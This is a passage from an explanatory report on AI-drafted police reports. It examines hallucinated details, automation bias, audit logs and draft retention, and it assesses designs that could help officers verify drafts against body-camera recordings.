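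Still, this is better evidence than the earlier, more favourable results. Supervisors in the survey by Boehme and colleagues thought that AI had made reports noticeably better and more complete, but they gave general impressions of the tool instead of rating reports without knowing who had used it. Axon's own double-blind study also favoured the edited drafts, but Axon didn't list accuracy among its criteria.

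The 92 supervisors tended to rate the AI-assisted reports as less complete, too, as one would expect if officers hadn't added everything the microphone missed.

### One error that stayed in and one that an officer caught

King County prosecutors warned police about an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. The error seems to have remained after the author's review. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) refers to "cases" of this kind, though it may be referring only to this report.

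This error is troubling because the author could have caught it without replaying the recording or recalling anyone's exact words. Police officers generally know which colleagues were with them at a call. The author either didn't read the name or didn't consider whether it belonged there, an easy mistake to make when the rest of the report is excellent. The prosecutors warned that an officer who testified that such a report was accurate "will be proven wrong", with "devastating" consequences for the case, the community and the officer.

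The false threat in the Australian test is a more encouraging example, because the officer who reviewed the draft found the woman's denial on the body-camera footage. But that officer was testing the tool on a past case and so had good reason to look for mistakes. An officer who has just finished a call and has two more waiting may not open the footage at all.

Individual cases can't establish what share of errors officers catch, because that requires counting both the errors they removed and the errors they missed. Usually nobody else hears about an error that an officer corrects, and a missed error becomes known only if a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or a supervisor notices it. The cases that reach the newspapers are a small and unrepresentative selection of both kinds.

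### Why plausible errors are hard to see

The best-known errors differ in what an officer would have to do to find them.

| Error | What would expose it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An officer turned into a frog (Heber City) | Reading the draft | Someone noticed, probably before filing |
| An officer was at the scene who wasn't (King County) | Remembering who was there | It stayed in the report |
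| A suspect was holding a knife (Carnegie Mellon) | Remembering the encounter or checking the source material | Officers missed it in the exercise |
| Someone had threatened a woman's life (Australia) | Playing the recording or remembering her answer | An officer testing the tool caught it |

People who proofread their own typing look for misspelt words, broken sentences and claims that make no sense, but a language model seldom produces these. As Peha notes, its hallucinations roughly fit the examples it learned from, so it tends to make up what usually happens. It might add earlier threats to a report of a domestic dispute, or say that an assault victim refused to go to hospital, because accounts of such incidents often include those details.

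Experienced officers have learned the same patterns from years of similar calls. An officer who reads *She told me he had threatened her before* may find the sentence familiar only because women in this situation often say something like it. Experience helps officers reject an absurd error such as a frog or a squirrel, but it can make them more likely to accept a false statement that fits the usual pattern.

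Memory isn't always a reliable check either. In an account published by Fortune, an Oklahoma City police sergeant called a draft "100% accurate" even though it included a fact the sergeant didn't remember hearing. The fact may well have been correct, and a recording can improve a report by supplying such details, but the sergeant could not have confirmed it from memory. Officers who get used to drafts containing true details they had forgotten have less reason to object to a false one, because they may assume they forgot that too. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment on a domestic violence report, reading false details also impaired people's memory of the incident, so an officer may become less able to check a draft while reading it.

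Some distortions are too slight to look like errors. The ACLU's *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias* warns that software could "spin things in subtle ways" that an officer doesn't notice. For example, a draft might state that a man "refused" to answer when he had only stayed silent for a moment, or that a caller "admitted" something she had volunteered. An officer might let both sentences pass even after comparing them with the recording.

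Attributing words to the wrong person is another mistake that is easy to overlook, because the words themselves are real. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested several AI systems on 118 minutes of publicly released British body-camera footage from 27 recordings. The system that did best on most measures attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer. Of the events it reported, 13.6% had no support in the recording.

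These figures aren't error rates for Draft One. The system analyses video as well as sound and lists events instead of writing a narrative, and police haven't used it. Mustafa and Husain also chose difficult material, with more severe and high-profile incidents than officers normally deal with. But every system they tested did worse on long recordings and noisy audio, where an officer's check would matter most and take the longest. They proposed having a person check the output against the footage, but didn't test how well people do this.

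Automation bias adds to these difficulties. Ferguson told Fortune he was concerned that the ease of the technology would make officers "sort of less careful with their writing". There is little experimental evidence on this among police officers. The Carnegie Mellon exercise comes closest, but it apparently didn't compare how officers treat the same text when it comes from AI and when it comes from a colleague. So it can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of correcting someone else's writing.

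Even a diligent officer may check drafts less and less, because checking takes time and most checks find no error. Suppose that a proper check takes ten minutes and one draft in five contains a serious error. An officer who catches half of the errors will spend nearly 17 hours checking 100 drafts, correct ten errors and miss another ten.

Now suppose a better version of the software makes only four serious errors in 100 drafts. The officer finds so few that they become less watchful and catch only one of the four. Three errors remain instead of ten, so the reports are more accurate even though the officer's review is worse. But the officer now spends the same 17 hours checking to make a single correction, and could reasonably wonder whether to keep doing it when busy. If officers then stopped checking, there would be four errors in every 100 reports instead of three, and a department would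 struggle to notice the difference.

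## Whether an agency can tell that its officers reviewed the drafts

To find out whether officers still check their drafts, a supervisor can look at the software's audit log, the body-camera recording, and the AI draft if anyone kept it. Until late 2025, agencies using Draft One had only the log and the recording.

### What the audit log records

Axon had promoted the audit log as its main transparency measure, so EFF asked police agencies for examples during its 2025 investigation. For Draft One, the log recorded only that a user had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings.

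A log that records only the request for a draft and the officer's signature doesn't show whether the officer reviewed the draft. Suppose a draft contains the false sentence *She told me he had threatened her before*. An officer who plays the recording, hears the caller say the opposite and deletes the sentence before signing would leave the same log as one who scrolls to the bottom and signs.

The time between the two entries is limited evidence of whether an officer reviewed the draft. A careful reading of a 600-word draft takes two or three minutes, so an officer who signs thirty seconds after requesting one can't have read it carefully before signing. That officer may still have reviewed it afterward, since officers who edit in Word sign before they start editing. A long gap doesn't show that the officer read the draft, because the officer may have been out on another call.

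According to EFF, the broader log of a user's activity also shows when an officer accesses a piece of evidence. An entry showing that an officer opened the recording shortly before signing is about the best evidence of verification in the log. The officer may have been checking a quotation, but could also have opened the recording without listening to it.

A missing signature could mean that the officer discarded the draft or that they copied up to half of it into a report. According to Axon's manual, officers can copy a draft in pieces of up to 250 characters, and the software prompts them for a signature only after they have copied half of it.

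By 2026 the log entries included the incident type, the charge level, the full wording of the acknowledgement and whether the officer had added details by narration. None of this shows whether the officer read the draft. Where an agency requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, the software has to calculate the share changed, but Axon does not list that figure among the log entries.

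Axon wrote in a customer newsletter, *AI Era Plan Q3 2025 Update* (2025), that audit trails, sign-offs and disclosures ensure that AI support is "always visible and human-verified". The log does make the use of AI visible to anyone with access to it, but its only evidence of verification is the officer's signature.

### Why Axon did not store the drafts

A copy of the AI draft would show what the officer changed, but Draft One originally discarded that draft for most users when they closed the browser tab. In a roundtable discussion that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". The company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

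Keeping drafts does create a burden. American prosecutors generally have to give the defence any evidence that could help the accused, and a draft that contradicts the filed report might qualify. Someone would have to find the draft, review it and hand it over, and the officer might then have to explain every difference in court.

Another Axon official argued that nobody would make an officer with a word processor save every version of a report. EFF rejects the comparison because an AI-assisted report, unlike a typed one, comes from two parties, Axon and the officer, and EFF thinks it should count as two records. EFF adds that even free word processors can track changes and save a document's history.

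EFF's argument is stronger, at least for the first version. When an officer deletes a sentence they typed, there is no doubt about who wrote the rest. But with Draft One, the discarded draft was the only direct record of what the software had contributed. Without it, an agency also couldn't tell whether the software had produced different accounts of the same recording when an officer asked for more than one draft.

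Discarding the draft also weakens the claim that officers answer for their reports. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say "the AI wrote that", which would be hard to disprove. Axon's chief executive said prosecutors never want to hear that excuse. An officer who really did overlook a software error would also have no way to prove that the software made it.

### Finding the AI-assisted reports

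An agency has to find its AI-assisted reports before it can check them. In September 2024, Alfred Ng, a reporter for Politico, surveyed seven agencies and found that administrators had no technical way to identify which reports contained AI text. Six months later, Lafayette's police also told EFF that their Draft One reports "are not searchable."

A records manager at the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 reports by searching for "draft one", words that appear in the office's required footer. Police in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, who also require a notice, found large numbers too.

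When Ng requested Draft One reports from police in Frederick, Colorado, in August 2024, the department asked Axon for help. A company representative replied that there was no filter for such reports, so the department would have to go through individual users' audit trails. Axon then followed up with an email, quoted by EFF, that said, "We track which reports use Draft One internally so I exported the data." A few days later, Axon sent code that let the department extract the list itself.

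Going through individual logs is a poor substitute for a list. EFF tried it with records from Monroe County, New York, and received hundreds of pages that didn't mention Draft One, apparently because the officers they covered weren't using it.

Axon has since removed most of this obstacle. In its 2025 newsletter, it announced usage reports that show how many drafts each user has generated and how many reports they have submitted or copied. Axon suggested using them to "identify champions, and target support", that is, to encourage use of the product, but a supervisor could also use them to choose reports to audit. In its July 2026 release notes, Axon (2026) also described a page that shows the events from its separate audit trails together.

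An agency that pastes Axon's drafts into another company's records system still has to match each draft with a finished report. Axon's log identifies the recordings used for each draft, so the matching should be possible, though tedious.

### How Axon responded to California's law

California's law requires an agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation. The agency must also keep an audit trail, which, according to a California State Senate press release, has to identify who created the report and any footage they relied on.

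An earlier version of the bill would have made agencies keep every draft and interim version, according to the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group. The group told KVPR (2025) that this would have burdened short-staffed departments and exposed them to liability. According to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025), lawmakers narrowed the audit-trail requirement and added that a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. The rule on drafts should ease some of the worry about disclosure, because a defence lawyer will find it harder to treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer once claimed.

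When the bill became law, EFF saw three ways for Draft One's customers to comply: Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or police could stop using it. Axon changed the product, scheduling the new feature for December 2025, just before the law took effect. Its May 2026 manual has full instructions for the feature.

Once an administrator turns on a setting called "Retain original drafts", the software stores each draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report, and authorised users can download the text. The software doesn't save the officer's later edits, so anyone who wants to see the changes has to compare the draft with the filed report. Axon offers the feature only in the United States, so police in Canada can't use it.

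Turning the setting on isn't always enough to comply, because a second setting deletes drafts along with the recordings they came from. If an agency keeps its reports longer than its videos, the second setting would delete drafts that California requires it to keep. Axon advises such agencies to leave the second setting off.

A stored draft shows which sentences the officer left alone, but not always where they came from, because Axon doesn't keep the notes that officers add for the model to use. If an officer wrongly wrote in a note that the man had threatened the caller before, the stored draft would contain the claim as though the software had generated it. The log would show only that the officer had supplied a note.

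A stored draft also cannot show whether the officer checked the sentences that stayed in the report. The table shows what evidence five officers would leave, not counting placeholders.

| What the officer did | Audit log | Stored draft compared with the filed report | Filed report compared with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked a correct draft | Request and signature | Identical | No error |
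| Signed a correct draft unread | Request and signature | Identical | No error |
| Removed a false sentence | Request and signature | One sentence gone | No error |
| Improved the style but left a false sentence | Request and signature | Many changes | One error |
| Signed a draft with a false sentence unread | Request and signature | Identical | One error |

If an agency counted the changes officers made to drafts, an officer who polished the style but missed an error would score highest. The agency also can't tell from any record whether an officer checked a correct draft or signed it without reading it.

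### Axon's own comparison of drafts and reports

Axon's "edit analysis" programme compares drafts with the reports officers submit. According to Axon's *FAQ* on the programme, a language model summarises what the officer changed, leaving out personal information, and a second pass removes any names, addresses or similar details that remain. Axon keeps the summaries, for up to seven years in some cases, and promises that no employee will look at an agency's data. Agencies can withdraw from the programme.

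The summaries cover changed words and phrases, as well as added content about physical evidence, statements by witnesses and suspects, and legal or procedural details. Axon says it wants to learn how accurate Draft One is so that it can improve the software. It doesn't present the programme as a way to monitor officers, and it doesn't appear to have published any results.

Those results could settle questions that the public evidence leaves open, such as how many drafts officers submit after changing only the placeholders, and whether most edits add missing facts or correct false ones. If officers made fewer corrections with each month of use while the software stayed the same, that would be a warning sign of automation bias, though they might also have learned to narrate better. Axon could also compare agencies that plant nonsense sentences in drafts with agencies that don't, to see whether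 officers who have to look for those sentences correct more of the real errors.

The summaries may be too vague for some of this. In Axon's example, which involves a man with a knife, the final summary reads "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon." A researcher couldn't tell from that whether the draft had been wrong about the knife or had left something out. The programme also seems to compare the two texts inside Draft One. If so, it would miss any changes officers make after pasting the draft into Word.

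More fundamentally, edits show only the errors officers caught. If officers corrected a false statement in 8% of drafts, the software might have made false statements in 8% of drafts or in 30%. To find any errors the officers missed, someone has to compare the finished reports with a source other than the draft.

### Checks in Boulder and Oklahoma City

Boulder planned monthly audits that would use body-camera footage to check whether officers had reviewed the drafts. Chief Stephen Redfearn told the COPS Office that the audits were meant "to ensure that they're using it properly". The Federation of American Scientists later wrote that Boulder had "tried" the monthly audit, but did not give a result.

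Boulder doesn't seem to have published how many reports it audited or how many errors it found. The Boulder Police Department concedes on its information page that drafts can contain mistakes, but it gives the officer's sign-off as the remedy and doesn't mention audits. When about 26 officers were using the software, Redfearn told the city's police oversight panel that the department had seen no problems "in all the test cases" (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2024). He apparently didn't say how many cases there were or how anyone had looked for problems.

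Auditing reports against footage is still the strongest check any agency has described, because it can expose a false sentence that the officer, supervisor and prosecutor all found plausible. But it can't confirm what the camera didn't capture, such as a smell or an event before the officer started recording.

Before Oklahoma City's police department began using Draft One, it compared AI drafts with reports that officers had written themselves. The comparison apparently took place in training sessions with acted scenes. "About half the time, no changes had to be made," detective Jason Lucas told the COPS Office, and the other times officers had to fill in missing information.

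This is the most concrete result that any agency has made public, and it favors the software. But Lucas didn't give the number of reports, and acted scenes are probably easier to transcribe than a fight outside a bar. The exercise also tested Draft One with officers who had been told to compare its drafts with their own reports, so it can't show how carefully they read their drafts now. Its main strength is that officers who write first have an account the draft hasn't influenced. But when the two accounts disagree, someone has to play the recording to learn which is right, and an officer who writes every report twice saves no time.

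Lucas's estimate suggests a way to use stored drafts to check whether officers review them. If half of all drafts need a change, an officer who reviews them properly has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving ten in a row untouched (0.5 to the tenth power). Ten untouched drafts in a row would therefore justify talking to the officer, though a single one would not. The test would be unfair to an officer who handles only simple calls or narrates unusually well, and an officer who knew about it could pass by changing a few words each time.

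Supervisor approval is much more common than either of these checks. A supervisor can spot a contradiction or a missing element of the offence, but the finished narrative reads equally well whether or not the officer checked it. In the blind experiment by Adams and co-authors, the lower accuracy of AI-assisted reports emerged only from hundreds of ratings, so a supervisor reading a single report is unlikely to notice it.

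Redfearn said that a supervisor in Boulder would make sure each report "conforms to what is seen". If that means watching the footage, the supervisor would be auditing every report, which would use up much of the time Draft One is supposed to save.

### How many reports an audit needs

An agency can avoid most of that work by checking a random sample, but a small sample is easy to misread. Suppose 5% of an agency's AI-assisted reports contain a material error, such as the false sentence about earlier threats. The chance that a randomly chosen report has no such error is 0.95, so the chance that 20 reports are all free of them is

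0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If 5% of an agency's reports contained errors, an audit of 20 reports would find no errors about 36% of the time, and the chief could announce in good faith that the reports were accurate. An audit of 60 would find none about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). An agency with a 14% error rate would also get a clean audit of 20 reports about 5% of the time, so a clean result doesn't rule out a rate that high.

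These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches 70% would find nothing in 49% of the 20-report audits and in 12% of the 60-report ones. The sample also has to be random, and officers shouldn't know in advance which reports are in it. Lafayette couldn't have drawn a random sample of its AI-assisted reports in 2025 because it had no list of them.

An agency that audited 20 reports a month would have checked 240 after a year, and would almost certainly have found some errors if the error rate was 5%. If the average recording lasts 20 minutes, listening to them all would take 80 hours, which a large department could easily spare but a department with ten officers might not.

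Even a precise error rate for filed reports doesn't measure how well officers review their drafts. A rate of 5% could mean that 5% of drafts were wrong and officers corrected none, or that 20% were wrong and officers corrected three-quarters. An agency that stores its drafts can tell which happened by comparing the recording with both the draft and the filed report.

Suppose an auditor does this for 60 reports and finds one material error in each of 12 drafts, and 3 of those errors remain in the filed reports. The officers corrected 9 of the 12, or 75%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the officers could be missing more than half of the errors or hardly any. The agency would need roughly 70 faulty drafts to narrow the estimate to about ten percentage points either way. At the same rate of errors, it would have to audit about 360 reports and listen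 to some 120 hours of recordings. No agency is publicly known to have tried it.

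## Designs that would make checking easier

Placeholders, planted sentences and signatures are meant to make officers pay attention, but they don't help an officer check whether a sentence such as *She told me he had threatened her before* is true. Other designs could help by giving the officer something independent to compare with the draft or by making the comparison quicker. Companies already sell some of these designs, but only one seems to have been tested with police in published studies. In that design, officers give their own account first, and the tests were small.

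### Taking the officer's account first

Stanley ends the ACLU white paper against AI drafts by suggesting that officers instead describe the incident aloud, and that software transcribe the account and lightly tidy it into a draft they can edit. The agency would keep the audio along with the written report.

Stanley's main reason is that a recording and an officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If software writes the report from the recording, only the recording is left, along with a summary that can alter what the officer remembers. Stanley also worries about officers who search someone without good grounds. The microphone may have picked up a remark that the officer never heard, and a draft that includes it could justify the search after the fact.

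In the call about the former partner, an officer who dictated an account first would probably say that the caller denied any earlier threats, or would leave the subject out. The software's draft would then be unlikely to include an invented threat. One person dictating in a parked car is also easier to transcribe than a conversation on a doorstep.

But a dictated report would contain only what the officer remembered. According to Fortune, the Oklahoma City sergeant didn't remember hearing another officer mention the colour of the suspects' car, so a dictated report would have left it out. The City of Boulder says one benefit of Draft One is that its drafts can supply details officers have forgotten.

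Motorola Solutions, which makes police radios and body cameras, sells a tool meant to offer both (Motorola Solutions, 2025). The officer first writes or dictates an account, then selects up to ten sources, such as body-camera footage and 911 calls. The software compares them with the account and points out discrepancies. Each draft lists the AI's suggestions and their sources, and a log keeps every version. If the colour of the car were added from the recording, a lawyer could see that the sergeant hadn't supplied it.

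The comparison can also go wrong. If the transcript dropped the word "no" from "no threats", the software might flag the officer's correct account as a discrepancy. The officer would have to play the recording to find out which was right, or might change the report to match the transcript without checking.

Draft One can also work from an officer's notes alone, but Axon doesn't store the notes, so nobody can later compare the report with them. An officer could preserve the original account by speaking it to the body camera at the end of the call, which Axon already recommends to get better drafts.

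There is little evidence from police. Mahesh Saptharishi, Motorola Solutions' chief technology officer, said the company's research found that officers who read an AI report or watched video before giving their own account unconsciously adopted what they saw or heard. The company doesn't appear to have published the study. *Law and (rec)order* (2020), an article on memory and body cameras, describes a study in which eleven officers wrote statements after a use-of-force training exercise, then watched their own footage and amended their statements. The amended statements were more accurate but still contained some errors. The study didn't involve AI, and eleven officers are too few to show whether the order of the steps caused the improvement.

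Even questions from an AI may affect the account. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second video of a robbery and write witness statements with GPT. They compared ordinary GPT with a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. People using the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall more closely. The study was small, had no group that wrote without AI, and drew its participants from a university network, so it provides little evidence about police.

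It does suggest caution about Draft One's prompts for extra detail, which the software generates from the transcript. If the transcript is missing the "no", a prompt might ask the officer to describe the earlier threats, and the officer would encounter the error before seeing any draft.

Dictation also saves less time than a finished draft is supposed to. Before Draft One, Fort Collins police let officers dictate reports to automatic transcription software. Sergeant Younger told ASIS International that each such change saved a little time but perhaps didn't reduce frustration. Motorola Solutions quotes a police sergeant in White Bear Lake, Minnesota, who said its tool cut report writing from an hour to 15 minutes. It's unclear how much of the 15 minutes officers spend resolving discrepancies.

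### Answering before the software does

Taking the officer's account first is an example of what researchers call cognitive forcing. The software makes people think about a problem before they can rely on its answer, often by having them commit to their own answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs on 199 people who had to choose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than if they just saw it with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most.

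Professionals can react similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and considered it less useful, but they took no longer over the task. An officer who has already recorded that a visit took place at six o'clock might likewise reject a draft that correctly puts it at eight.

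Neither experiment involved police, but a short version would be easy to try with them. Before seeing the draft report on a domestic call, the officer could answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the caller reported earlier threats and whether anyone was hurt. The software could then highlight any sentence that conflicts with those answers. This might take a minute or two per report. Agencies choose their own settings, though, and could still reject the feature if officers dislike it. Most of Axon's early customers turned down planted sentences.

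### Linking each sentence to the recording

An officer who doubts a sentence in a draft has to check it against the recording, and finding the right passage can take longer than listening to it. Code Four, a start-up with nearly 140 law enforcement agencies as customers, adds links to its drafts, almost like citations. Its chief executive, George Cheng, says in StateScoop's *Police AI platform uses ‘Easter eggs’ to verify human review* that each link leads to a piece of evidence. The officer has to check the statement against that evidence and then remove the link.

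Suppose a 400-word draft has 25 sentences, each linked to the right 20 seconds of a forty-minute recording. An officer could check the whole draft in a little over eight minutes. Clicking *She told me he had threatened her before* would play the caller saying that there had been no threats. Time stamps could also expose swapped events. If the draft put a search before the driver's consent, the search would have the later time stamp.

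Linking each sentence in the report to its source only works if the link plays the audio. If the transcript dropped a "no", a link to the transcript would show the officer the same error. Links also can't reveal what the report left out, because there is no sentence to click on, and a short clip can mislead if the caller corrected herself ten minutes later.

Removing a link doesn't prove that the officer followed it, just as deleting a placeholder doesn't prove that the officer had nothing to add. It may also deprive later readers of useful information. Mustafa and Husain argue that people who want to contest an AI-generated claim need to know which part of the footage it cites. They point out that police hold the footage and the logs, while defendants see them only through disclosure. An agency could preserve this information by keeping a copy of the draft with its links.

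Other products offer less precise help. Draft One displays the recording and transcript beside the draft, but Axon's May 2026 manual doesn't describe links from individual sentences to either one. Motorola Solutions' tool lists the sources of the AI's suggestions, but a source may be a whole recording rather than a specific moment in it.

Code Four doesn't appear to have published a test of whether links help officers catch more errors. Carahsoft, a reseller, claims in *Law Enforcement AI Platform for Police Reports & Digital Evidence* that "source-linked" drafts cut writing time by 65% on average, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors officers catch. The best indirect support comes from Spearing and colleagues, whose participants were less affected by a false AI report if they watched the footage. Links would make the footage easier to consult, though a few short clips may protect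 people less than watching the incident.

### Marking uncertain passages

Speech-recognition software can usually give each word a confidence score. A drafting tool could use these scores to highlight sentences based on doubtful audio, such as the one about the "bank pen" in Arvada, so that the officer could check those first.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* describes a system that doesn't mark uncertain passages, despite what its title suggests. Nine of the paper's eleven authors worked at Axon, and the system closely resembles Draft One, with the same signature and placeholders for missing facts. The paper reports that officers in the pilot rated the drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average, but not how many errors they caught.

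Draft One's "not recommended" label for poor audio applies to the whole file, so it doesn't show an officer who uses the file anyway which sentences in the report to doubt.

Highlighting could save a lot of time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 drafts have 20 sentences each, and 20 of the 2,000 sentences are false. If the software highlights 200 sentences, including 12 of the false ones, officers could play the audio for all 200 in just over an hour, at 20 seconds each, and find up to 12 errors.

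If highlights marked 12 of 20 errors, the other eight would be in sentences without a highlight, which officers may assume are correct. Officers who would otherwise catch ten of the 20 by checking everything would catch only two more if the highlights led them to check only the marked sentences. Highlights are especially likely to miss hallucinations, because the language model can make up a refusal or a threat from a transcript in which every word is clear. Axon hasn't reported testing highlights of this kind with officers.

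### Training officers in the errors AI makes

In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Peha proposes training that goes well beyond the software's features. Officers would first learn enough about how the software works to stop thinking of it as infallible, then study the mistakes AI tends to make, which differ from those people make.

For the call about the former partner, an officer might learn to be suspicious of details that are typical of such calls, and to check who said what and whether the report has left out a "no". Practice would probably help more than warnings, which did little on their own in the experiments with the misleading economics article.

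Training takes up officers' time once, rather than on every report. A two-hour course for 100 officers would take 200 hours, the same as one extra minute on each of 12,000 reports. But the effect of training may fade as officers get used to drafts that are mostly right.

Nobody seems to have published a test of such training with police. The officers in the Carnegie Mellon exercise hadn't had this training, so their results can't show whether it works. The memo calls for research on this. In a simple experiment, researchers could train half of a group of officers, give everyone the same faulty reports and recordings, and repeat the test six months later.

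### Spending the time the software saves

These designs work only if officers spend time on the checks, but vendors market the software as a way to save time. Truleo and Axon have claimed time savings of 80% to 90%, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Axon tells agencies that when eight officers each save an hour per shift, the agency gains the equivalent of an extra eight-hour shift. If those officers spent half of that hour checking their drafts, the agency would gain only four hours.

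Checking a report against the full recording can take nearly as long as the software saves. In Axon's own pilot, officers reported saving 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual time, which implies that a report normally took about 52 minutes. Playing a 20-minute recording from start to finish would use up all but about two minutes of that saving. The randomised trial in Manchester found no significant time saving.

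Better tools make each check faster. With links, the officer could check all 25 sentences in about eight minutes and still keep nearly 14 of the 22 minutes saved. An agency that wanted to save more time could require officers to play the audio only for statements about threats, weapons, injuries and consent. If a draft had five such statements, checking them would take less than two minutes, and the false sentence about earlier threats would be among them.

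Making checks quicker helps, but they are still easy to skip. An officer with two calls waiting can save eight minutes by removing the links without opening them, and an agency that measures only how fast reports come in will rate that officer as more efficient. The agency would have to treat checking as part of the work and leave time for it in the shift.

Axon plans to have Draft One learn each agency's style, which could leave officers more time to check facts. But it could also remove one of their few reasons to read the text closely, since an officer who no longer has to reformat the dates may not notice that one is wrong.

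Mustafa and Husain observe that police have judged AI tools for body-camera video by whether users accept them and how much time they save, not by whether the output is true to the evidence. To measure both accuracy and time, an agency comparing two products could give officers practice drafts with known errors, along with the recordings, and count how many errors they find and how many minutes they take with each product.
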